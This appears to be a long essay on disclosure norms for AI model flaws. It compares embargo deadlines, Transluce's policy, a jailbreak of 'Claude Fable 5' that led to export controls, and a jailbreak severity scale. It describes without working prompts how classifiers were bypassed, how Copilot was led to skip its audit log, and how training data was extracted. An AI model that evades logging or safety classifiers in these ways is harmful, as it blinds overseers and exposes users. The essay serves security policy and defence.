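# Disclosure norms for flaws in AI models that developers can patch silently

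## The argument for telling the developer first

The case for telling an AI developer about a flaw before publishing it comes almost entirely from software security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw tells the company, stays silent for a set period (the embargo) and then publishes, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Practitioners argued about it for more than a decade before it became normal, and in late 2026 they are arguing again about how long the embargo should last.

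### From open mailing lists to deadlines

The dispute began with full disclosure, the practice of publicly posting the details of a security hole. Previously, these details had circulated only among people whom insiders trusted. Mailing lists such as Bugtraq now carried them to both attackers and defenders. Critics predicted chaos from the start. Six years later, according to an article from USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, the internet had not collapsed, but full disclosure still had critics.

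The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) took a middle position. It had relayed reports between finders and software companies since 1988, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a message to Bugtraq, that the centre would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The date could change if attackers were already using the flaw or if fixing it required a new version of a technical standard.

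CERT/CC still uses a 45-day deadline, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains why. Large organisations already find 45 days tough, so a shorter deadline would achieve little. Staying silent until a fix exists would also fail, because finders who see no responsible route to publication often go public on their own to force the company to act. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* adds that a finder may have to publish before the agreed date if the vendor does not respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the vulnerability exists.

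Scott Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives vulnerability reports. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, asked finders to work with the vendor while it built a patch, and afterwards to publish only what users need to protect themselves, with no instructions for an attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier replied on the mailing list Information Security News that a return to secrecy would bring back denial and inaction. But Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, called giving the vendor a head start a good idea, as long as the finder can still threaten to publish.

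Researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, recount that they had worked for over a decade under a form of coordinated disclosure in which the vendor chose the disclosure date (Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so the team set a 90-day deadline, with a 14-day extension if a patch was about to be released. From 2021 it also held back the details for 30 days after a timely patch to give users time to install it.

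In July 2025 Project Zero added a step at the start of its process. Within about a week of sending a report, it would publicly name the vendor and the product, and give the date of the report and the date on which the 90 days run out, but no technical details (Willis 2025). The notice was meant for companies that build other firms' components into their own products and often learn late that a fix exists. Project Zero logged these notices in *Reporting Transparency 2025* and continued the log for 2026. The step would also suit AI models, though it wasn't designed for them. If a developer changes a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's own servers) the day after it receives a report, there is still a dated public notice. The notice proves only that someone sent a report, not that the flaw was real.

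### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses AI to find vulnerabilities in other organisations' software. On 16 November 2026 it cut the time it gives those organisations before it publishes a flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, down from 90 days for both. The new limits apply to reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30, and will release full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. The limit for flaws that attackers are already using stays at seven days.

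Anthropic gives two reasons for its new limits. Models now help write fixes, so repairs can take less time. And when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw can no longer be expected to stay secret for three months. Anthropic reports that such rediscovery is rising but gives no figure. It expects repairs to take longer for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a specification, and will agree on a timetable with the vendor in those cases. The new limits do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed. The policy covers flaws in other people's software and sets no deadline for an outsider who finds a flaw in Claude.

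Project Zero had announced its own change three days earlier, based on the same diagnosis but with a slower timetable. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, set a flat 90-day disclosure deadline effective immediately, falling to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028. Vendors had told the team that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that Project Zero's reports would be handled before more serious ones, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying.

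Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a disclosure date, because the damage a flaw could do has no bearing on how likely an attacker is to find it. Anthropic gives milder flaws an extra 15 days. Project Zero also no longer stays silent for 30 days after a patch, because it believes attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic still waits 30 days. If Project Zero is right about the speed of attackers, that wait mostly keeps information from defenders.

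*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's October proposal, under which distributors and hosting providers would learn of critical flaws in widely used software before the public, so that they could prepare defences. OpenAI has not decided how long this period of early notice should last. It asked maintainers and operators about the length, and about how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak.

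### The argument in five premises

Behind all these policies lies one argument, which runs as follows:

1. Publishing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers.
2. The developer can fix the flaw.
3. The developer will fix it within the embargo.
4. The fix reaches the people who use the product.
5. Readers can still check the finding after the embargo ends.

Therefore the finder should tell the developer, wait, and then publish.

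The first four premises explain why delaying public disclosure protects people. The last concerns what the public loses by the delay. If it holds, the public gets the same evidence a little later, but otherwise the public may get only the finder's word. People in software security have had little reason to state this premise because it held without any effort for most of the field's history.

How well the argument works depends on who holds the product. Installed software runs on the user's machine. Cloud services run on the provider's servers, as do hosted models, which people reach through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model themselves.

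### What early publication gives an attacker

Culp's evidence was the computer worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each exploited a vulnerability for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and in some cases the worm's author had kept the published file names and code. The worms are good evidence that attackers use what researchers publish, but weaker evidence for an embargo, because by Culp's account the patches had been available long before the worms, some for as much as a year. Culp's cases support leaving out the attack code, since a finder who waited for the patch and then posted the same instructions would still have made the same worms possible.

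Project Zero argues that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws makes no real difference to attackers in the short term. A typical report from the team covers one of the several parts an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another way in. The team acknowledges that some attackers wait for disclosed flaws that need little extra work, such as errors of design or logic.

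Many attacks on hosted AI require no tools, only a description of what to type. In July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security-training company, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a firm's files, would summarise a document without leaving any entry in the audit log, the record of who opened what. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the whole attack consisted of asking Copilot not to link to the file. Publishing flaws of this type early helps attackers more directly than it does with most installed software. Early publication of a model's habit of flattering its users is less risky, because the habit offers an attacker little to exploit.

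The argument for telling the developer first is weaker when attackers can find the same flaw themselves. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers have similar tools. The more often attackers find a flaw unaided, the less they learn from publication, and the more a long silence harms users who could have protected themselves.

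If a model's weights are open, delaying publication of a jailbreak (an input that gets the model to answer what its safeguards should refuse) prevents little of the harm that publication may do. The jailbreak will work just as well after an embargo as before on every copy already downloaded.

### Whether the fix comes in time

A 90-day deadline has worked well for installed software. Between February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day extension, and July 2025, Google's Project Zero counted 1,927 vulnerabilities under its deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. The remaining 60, about 3 per cent, became public with no patch available. Google has otherwise extended a deadline only ten times, once for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors that became public 216 days after Project Zero reported them.

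These figures come mostly from established vendors and from a longer deadline than the coming one. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects face a harder task. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by late November, of which 629 had a confirmed patch. Many of the findings may be recent and some patches may lack confirmation, so this one-in-eight share is not a failure rate. Still, Anthropic is holding serious reports that have run past 90 days, which Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* is three times the new deadline, and it has given those maintainers 30 more days.

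A company that hosts its own product has no such excuse. It controls every copy and need not wait for a monthly release. Three dated cases, all from Microsoft, give a mixed picture of how much time this saves:

- Azure Synapse Analytics, a cloud data service. The security company Tenable reported on 10 March 2022 that a user could gain full control of a virtual machine. By the timeline in Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Synapse Analytics Privilege Escalation*, Microsoft began patching 51 days later, and on day 69 Tenable found the flaw gone from every region it tested.
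- The Copilot audit log. Pistachio reported the flaw on 4 July 2025 and saw different behaviour by 10 July. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August, day 44.
- Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that certain administrative changes left no log entry. Datadog sent its report on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft had restored the logging by 5 October, day 33 at the latest.

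Two of the three fixes would have missed a 30-day deadline, but all three would have met a 90-day one. The second case is the most informative, because Microsoft changed the behaviour within a week but took more than five further weeks to complete the repair.

These flaws all lay in the software around the model or in an ordinary cloud service, where an engineer can find the faulty code, so none of the repairs required changing what a model had learned. It is less certain whether a developer can repair the model itself or will only block the wording in the report. The developer of an open-weight model can train and release a better version but cannot alter the copies that people already have.

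### Who receives the fix

The worms Culp describes spread because few people had installed the patches. The time between a fix and its installation, called the patch gap, has been the weak point of installed software ever since. Willis describes an earlier delay. After a chip maker passes a finished driver fix to phone manufacturers, they may take months to build it into an update. Willis counts a vulnerability as fixed only when the user has installed that update.

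Anyone can compare a patch for installed software with the previous version and see where the flaw was. Language models have made the gap between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. Silvanovich considers it reasonable to assume that exploitation follows a patch immediately.

Hosting removes most of this problem. When the provider updates its servers, every customer gets the fix without installing anything. BornCity's *Accusation*, a commentary on the Synapse dispute, makes this point about fixes to cloud services. Outsiders also have no patch file to study. Someone who finds a flaw in a hosted model therefore has little reason to stay silent once the fix is live everywhere, and the embargo can end then.

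*Security industry call to action*, published in 2021 by the cloud security company Wiz, describes exceptions in which the provider could not complete the fix alone. Amazon's default access rules were too permissive. It corrected them for new customers, but changing existing customers' settings risked breaking their systems, so it sent emails, which many recipients missed or ignored. After a leak of access keys in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service, each customer had to replace its keys by hand. In the Copilot case, Microsoft corrected the logging from August 2025 onwards, but no update could fill the gaps in its customers' earlier logs.

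For open-weight models, the patch gap never ends. A repaired release reaches only those who choose to replace their copy, and people who have adapted the old weights must repeat that work. An embargo can still give companies that serve the model to the public time to add filters in front of it, which resembles the head start for distributors in OpenAI's plan. This protects only the users of those services.

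### What readers can check afterwards

When a finder publishes a flaw in installed software, a doubtful reader can install the old version, test for the flaw, and then run the same test on the patched version. One reason Project Zero gives for publishing details after a fix is that defenders use them to test whether the fix is correct. On several occasions, the vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

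When a provider patches a hosted product, it replaces the only copy, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a flaw has been fixed. Even Project Zero, with its resources and standing, struggles with this. Silvanovich calls whether a vendor has fixed a bug a "somewhat unresolved" question, particularly for code that vendors neither ship to users nor publish. The team often exchanged several messages with a vendor over a single report, and its publication dates no longer depend on whether the bug has been fixed.

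An individual finder is in a weaker position. When Pistachio's researcher went back on 10 July to gather more evidence, the behaviour had changed, but Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as "reproducing", the stage before work on a fix begins. He feared that Microsoft would say it could not reproduce the problem. Microsoft did not say this, and later rated the flaw "important", but his worry was reasonable. He had also lost some of his own evidence, because Copilot shortens old conversations and he could no longer show an instance of the log failing by chance.

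Readers are best placed to check a finding when the model's weights are open, because anyone who has kept the file can rerun the test years later on the exact model the finder used.

| Premise | Installed software | Cloud service | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early publication helps attackers | Yes, though most reports need further work | Yes, until the provider deploys a fix | Yes for security vulnerabilities, and a working prompt needs no further work | Yes, but later publication helps almost as much |
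| The developer can fix the flaw | Usually | Usually | Usually in the surrounding software, less surely in the model | Only in a new release |
| The fix comes within the embargo | About 97% within 90 days plus the extension; unproven at 30 | Likely within 90 days | Likely within 90 days for the surrounding software | Depends on the next release |
| The fix reaches users | Only when they install it | At once, unless customers must change keys or settings | At once, though past damage remains | Only those who replace their copy |
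| Readers can check afterwards | Yes, on an old version | Only from the evidence the finder kept | Only from the evidence the finder kept | Yes, on any saved copy |

For a hosted model, the customary 90-day embargo is longer than a fix needs to reach users. A finder who reports the flaw before collecting proof may also be unable to record it, because the developer may already have patched it. With open weights, the finder has more time to collect proof and less to gain from delaying publication.

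### Unrecorded fixes in cloud services

Cloud providers met this problem before AI developers did. The public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each vulnerability it includes a number, which security staff use to track what affects them. An older rule, which the Cloud Security Alliance criticised, limited the list to vulnerabilities in software that customers control or can install, so it excluded flaws in a provider's own servers. Wiz complained in 2021 that such flaws had no identifier, severity score or proper channel for notifying customers, and called for a public database. In June 2022 it launched one that volunteers help to fill.

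The same month, the Synapse dispute became public. Tenable had asked Microsoft for news six times before noticing on 2 May that the flaw was disappearing. On 1 June Microsoft told Tenable that it had patched the flaw but did not consider it a security issue. Tenable disputed this and closed the case, and on 6 June Microsoft accepted that the flaw was a security issue. By then Tenable's tests showed that the fix was in place, so neither side could settle the argument by repeating the attack in front of a third party.

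Tenable's chief executive, Amit Yoran, accused Microsoft of patching silently and leaving its customers uninformed. Microsoft replied, in The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*, that it assigned CVE numbers only where customers had to act, and here they did not. This policy is partly reasonable, because security teams already receive more alerts than they can read, and an alert that requires no action takes time away from one that does. But the policy uses notices only to tell customers what to do, and a customer may also want to know whether someone used the flaw before the fix and how often the provider has flaws of that sort.

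Two years later, Microsoft changed its position. *Toward greater transparency* (2024) concedes that cloud providers had kept quiet about flaws that required nothing of customers, and commits Microsoft to issuing CVE numbers for critical cloud vulnerabilities whether or not customers must act. New CVE rules had encouraged this step. They recommend assigning a number if a flaw could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to act or assess their risk. They also forbid refusing a number solely because of the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence. To deal with the overload of alerts, Microsoft added a filter that lets customers hide entries that need no action.

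SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports the same commitment from Google. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* now include a critical 2026 entry on a flaw that could have let an attacker take over other customers' code repositories. The entry says readers don't need to do anything because Google has already dealt with the flaw. Providers had long considered such notices pointless, but two of the largest now publish them routinely.

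The commitment covers only flaws rated "critical", and the provider decides which flaws those are. Pistachio met this limit in August 2025. Microsoft first told the company that CVE numbers were for fixes that customers must install, which was Microsoft's position before 2024. When Pistachio quoted the newer policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", so no number was due. It had no plans to tell customers either. Pistachio objected that a firm which relies on its audit log for legal compliance has a risk to assess, which the CVE rules list as a ground for assigning a number. Heise online's *AI assistant* adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had shown the logging fault at a security conference in August 2024. Microsoft left the fault unfixed for a year after that public demonstration, then fixed it in six weeks once it received a private report. That counts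 in favour of telling the developer first, although the finder had to publish before customers heard anything.

Flaws in hosted AI products now receive CVE numbers. VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* lists one from 2026 in Copilot itself, CVE-2026-26129, which Microsoft repaired centrally. The flaw is a failure to neutralise special characters in an input, a familiar type of software fault that the CVE system can easily describe. Such an entry records the developer's own acknowledgement that the flaw existed, but it does not let later readers run the old version or guarantee that the repair will last. Microsoft had restored the missing log entries in Copilot Studio by October 2025, but Datadog Security Labs kept testing and found that two of the four types of event had again stopped appearing reliably. They were still unreliable in March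 2026.

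## Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

The argument for telling the developer first depends on early publication helping attackers and on the developer being able to fix the flaw. Both are usually true of software bugs. But when a chatbot flatters a depressed user, there is no attacker, and the developer may not know how to stop the behaviour. Some evaluators therefore give developers advance notice of only certain kinds of flaw.

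### From vulnerabilities to flaws

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that software security's definition of a vulnerability is too narrow for AI. The CVE programme counts a weakness only if someone can exploit it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A hiring model that ranks women lower than equally qualified men may damage none of these. Cattell et al. proposed the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's intent and scope.

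A model's intent is what its developer says it is for, and its scope is the limits the developer states. The developer sets out both in a model card, a document published with the model. If the developer of an image generator promises in the card that it will show members of each profession at their real demographic rates, a finder can test that promise. The same behaviour may be a flaw in one model and not in another, because some developers release a model without safeguards and say so.

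The proposal also changes what a finder has to prove. One working demonstration is enough to prove a software bug, but every AI model makes mistakes, so one wrong answer usually proves little. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one email, or even thousands, may lead only to a small update of the training data, whereas a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more useful. Some failures are unacceptable even once, while others, such as bias, show up only in a large, representative sample of answers.

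Under their scheme, the finder submits inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim and whether they violate the model card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at data too sensitive to show the finder. In ordinary software disclosure, a finder whose report the vendor rejects can only go public. The scheme would also keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them periodically, because a flaw fixed in one version may return in the next, as happened when log entries disappeared again from Copilot Studio.

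The main weakness is that the developer writes the card that sets the standard. The card can exclude any known issue that the developer does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within a year, so a developer could list flattery as a known limitation and have grounds to reject every report of it. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by requiring the card to cover any purpose for which enough people use the model, even if the developer never planned for it. This would bring medical questions to a general chatbot within scope, for example, but would not stop the developer from excluding a fault by declaring it in advance.

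In this scheme the developer hears first, whatever the flaw.

### When Transluce gives notice

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, does not promise developers that. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
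2. Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Ordinary cybersecurity vulnerabilities generally qualify, as do a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards: those tied to dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request.

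Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, it will generally publish within 60 days of that notice, which is twice Anthropic's new limit for serious software flaws. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. If the flaw probably affects other companies' systems, Transluce may warn those companies too.

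Most problems with a model's conduct count as behavioural flaws. Transluce's examples include flattery, manipulation, deception, hate speech, the grooming of children and poor handling of mental health. It decides case by case whether to disclose such a flaw and whether to tell the developer first, and weighs three factors:

- whether a specific fix is feasible, or the problem is an unsolved scientific one
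- whether the developer is likely to fix it during the notice period
- whether silence in that period helps or harms the public, who might use the news to choose a safer product

These factors test the first three premises behind an embargo. If all three premises are false, the embargo has no purpose. Transluce's factors do not include whether readers will still be able to check the finding after the developer has been notified. Transluce may withhold some test cases to check a repair, but this helps Transluce more than it helps a doubtful reader.

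Read strictly, the third condition classifies a jailbreak that helps people make weapons as a behavioural flaw if no fix is feasible, even though the lack of a fix makes it more dangerous. But an exception for hazardous information lets Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models and other systems that no one can patch. It may also tell the developer more than it tells the public. A finder should decide how long to wait based on whether a fix is possible, and how much to publish based on how dangerous the details are.

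Transluce may also skip advance notice for developers that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers, or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour (a promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers). This gives companies a reason to treat testers well, but it could harm users, who did not choose the company's legal policy, if a working attack came out before the patch. Transluce can avoid that by publishing the finding without the attack.

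### Google's objection to jailbreak reports

Google does not think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote and dispute this position in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

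A thumbs-down on one of Google's AI answers brought no acknowledgement, and its form for legal complaints carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked, which an engineer would need to know. Other companies do little better. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and enclosed redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

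Google is right about jailbreaks in general because no developer knows how to prevent them all, but developers can often block individual jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right about those. Google's conclusion would not follow even if every repair took years, because a developer that needs longer to fix a flaw has more reason to hear about it early. Slow repairs are a better argument against long embargoes, because a finder cannot reasonably stay silent for years. The finder can instead disclose that a jailbreak exists and keep the working prompt private.

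### Four flaws compared

A universal jailbreak is the clearest case for advance notice. Hardly anyone defends it, criminals can use it, and the developer can usually block it. An embargo achieves more when the jailbreak is hard to find. The UK's AI Security Institute found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Keeping one jailbreak secret for sixty days will stop some unskilled attackers but will do little against a capable team.

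Flattery that harms vulnerable users fails Transluce's second condition because the harm comes from ordinary use, without an attacker. The people affected do not know that the model is misleading them, and an embargo leaves them exposed for longer by delaying the warning that publication would give them and their families. The best argument for notifying the developer first is that it may be able to act within days, for instance by restoring an earlier version. That would justify a few days' notice, but not silence until the repair is complete. Even a few days may allow the developer to change the model before anyone else has tested the claim.

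Biased output is harder to classify because people may disagree about whether there is a flaw. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased but that later proves biased against a group the auditor did not examine. They think members of the group need to know so that they can adapt, and that the developer deserves a chance to correct the problem. Attackers gain nothing from learning about the bias. The better reason to contact the developer is that the finder may be wrong. The developer can see far more of the model's answers and may be able to show that the finder's sample was skewed. It may also reject a sound report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check, which is why the proposal includes a panel. A finder who contacts the developer for this reason offers it a right of reply, as a journalist would, and replying to the figures need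 not take months.

The leaking of memorised private text belongs with the security vulnerabilities, although it resembles a behavioural flaw. Google researchers found an attack that made ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after the usual 90 days. Cattell and colleagues class the problem as a systematic error, alongside an image classifier that mislabelled pictures. But once such an attack is public, anyone can use it to collect other people's personal details. Those people may never have used the product and cannot protect themselves by switching to another, as users of a flattering chatbot can. Whether the people at risk can protect themselves is a better guide to advance notice than whether the fault lies in the code or in the training. A developer can block the known attack quickly, but the text stays in the model until the developer retrains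 it.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to restrict the release of a leading AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, for defensive work. Because Fable was for the public, Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests.

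Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past those safeguards within days. They told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. At their suggestion, he also raised it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

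At 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The administration saw the finding as a threat to national security and asked the National Security Agency to help review it. The agency believed that someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The workaround gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia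 or other countries of concern might deploy the models, Reuters reported.

Anthropic judged the same finding to be minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, the company called it a narrow potential jailbreak that had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested this claim on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

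Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic measured what Amazon's researchers had got out of the model, while officials worried about what others might get using the same method. Weak results do not rule out that risk, because a careful finder demonstrates a jailbreak on harmless material. But the government's order included no technical details, and Anthropic named the models that anyone could compare.

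Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her the research privately, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The letter therefore reflects the profession's view of the order and of AI's general abilities, but adds little independent evidence about the finding itself.

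The sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company at first refused to act and called the problem "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. In July, Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He added that other departments had not formally reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

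Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable became publicly available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

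Moussouris had predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defensive work. Security experts quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) expected a fix to take weeks, with no guarantee against new jailbreaks. A fix proved possible and took less than three weeks, but it had a drawback, as Moussouris had expected. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

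Transluce's definition is hard to apply to this case because people disputed all three of its conditions. Moussouris considered the behaviour desirable, Anthropic denied that it gave attackers meaningful help, and it was unclear whether a fix was feasible until one existed. A finder who applied the definition on 11 June could reasonably have called the finding a behavioural flaw and published it at once, but by the next evening the government had treated it as a national emergency.

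Amazon gave advance notice, but it told the government before the two companies, Amazon and Anthropic, had agreed on how serious the flaw was. Giving advance notice doesn't normally stop a finder from telling officials, and one who suspects a danger to the public may have good reason to do so. Once the government knew, Anthropic could hardly repair the flaw silently. It published a timeline, the comparison with other models and the limits of the fix, but the public cannot repeat Amazon's work on Fable as it stood on 9 June. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

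### Grading a jailbreak

After the dispute Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores four things and adds up the results:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
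- breadth: how many different attack tasks the same technique works on
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The total sets a minimum. A grader may raise the level, for example because no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further assessment. The score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

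Going by Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would also seem to score zero. The grader would then never consider breadth, which was close to what the officials feared. If the finder has shown only harmless results, the grader has to try the technique on harder tasks before scoring it zero. Otherwise the score will reflect the finder's caution rather than the danger.

The discoverability score creates a different problem, because keeping a technique confidential lowers the flaw's official severity. A technique that is already public gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. The score is a fair measure of the current danger, but a developer could cite a low one as a reason not to hurry, even though it would rise as soon as someone else found the technique.

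CNAS proposes similar measures and adds depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only on a single reply or also through a long conversation or an extended autonomous task. It would also change who does the grading, with CAISI and the NSA reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying it on other companies' models, judging its severity and authorising publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale but point out that developers gain from low scores, so they want independent experts to hear appeals, much as Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024. The government was not neutral in June either, since it was already in litigation with Anthropic over another matter. An appeal to someone independent of both would be useful whether the developer or the government does the grading.

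The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks. It offers no way to grade flattery or bias, which should not be measured by how much capability an attacker gains. It also sets no deadline for telling the public about a jailbreak.

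## What a silent patch repairs and what it removes

The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's report blocks one way to use the model's ability to attack software but doesn't remove that ability. Many developers explain less about their repairs than Anthropic did, so when a harmful answer disappears, an outsider can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or only blocked the reported request. The outsider also can no longer show that the flaw existed.

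### Five ways to respond to a report

A request to a hosted model passes through several layers, and the developer can intervene at any of them. Software in front of the model may block the request. If the request gets through, the model processes it together with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation. The answer depends on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. More software may check the answer before the user sees it.

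The developer's easiest response is to block the inputs in the report and close copies of them. A filter covers more because it screens for a whole type of request or answer, as Anthropic's classifier does. The developer can also edit the system prompt, which changes the model's instructions but not its weights, or change the weights by retraining. Other options are to roll back to an earlier version or withdraw the model.

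| Response | What it repairs | What survives underneath | What an outsider can still observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the reported examples | The inputs in the report | The flaw, which other inputs may reach | A refusal, and perhaps the old behaviour after rewording |
| Adding a filter | Requests or answers that the filter recognises | Everything the model learned, and any case the filter misses | Refusals, including some of harmless requests |
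| Editing the system prompt | Behaviour that the old wording caused or new wording can restrain | Tendencies from training, which may return with the next edit | The edit itself, if the provider publishes its prompts |
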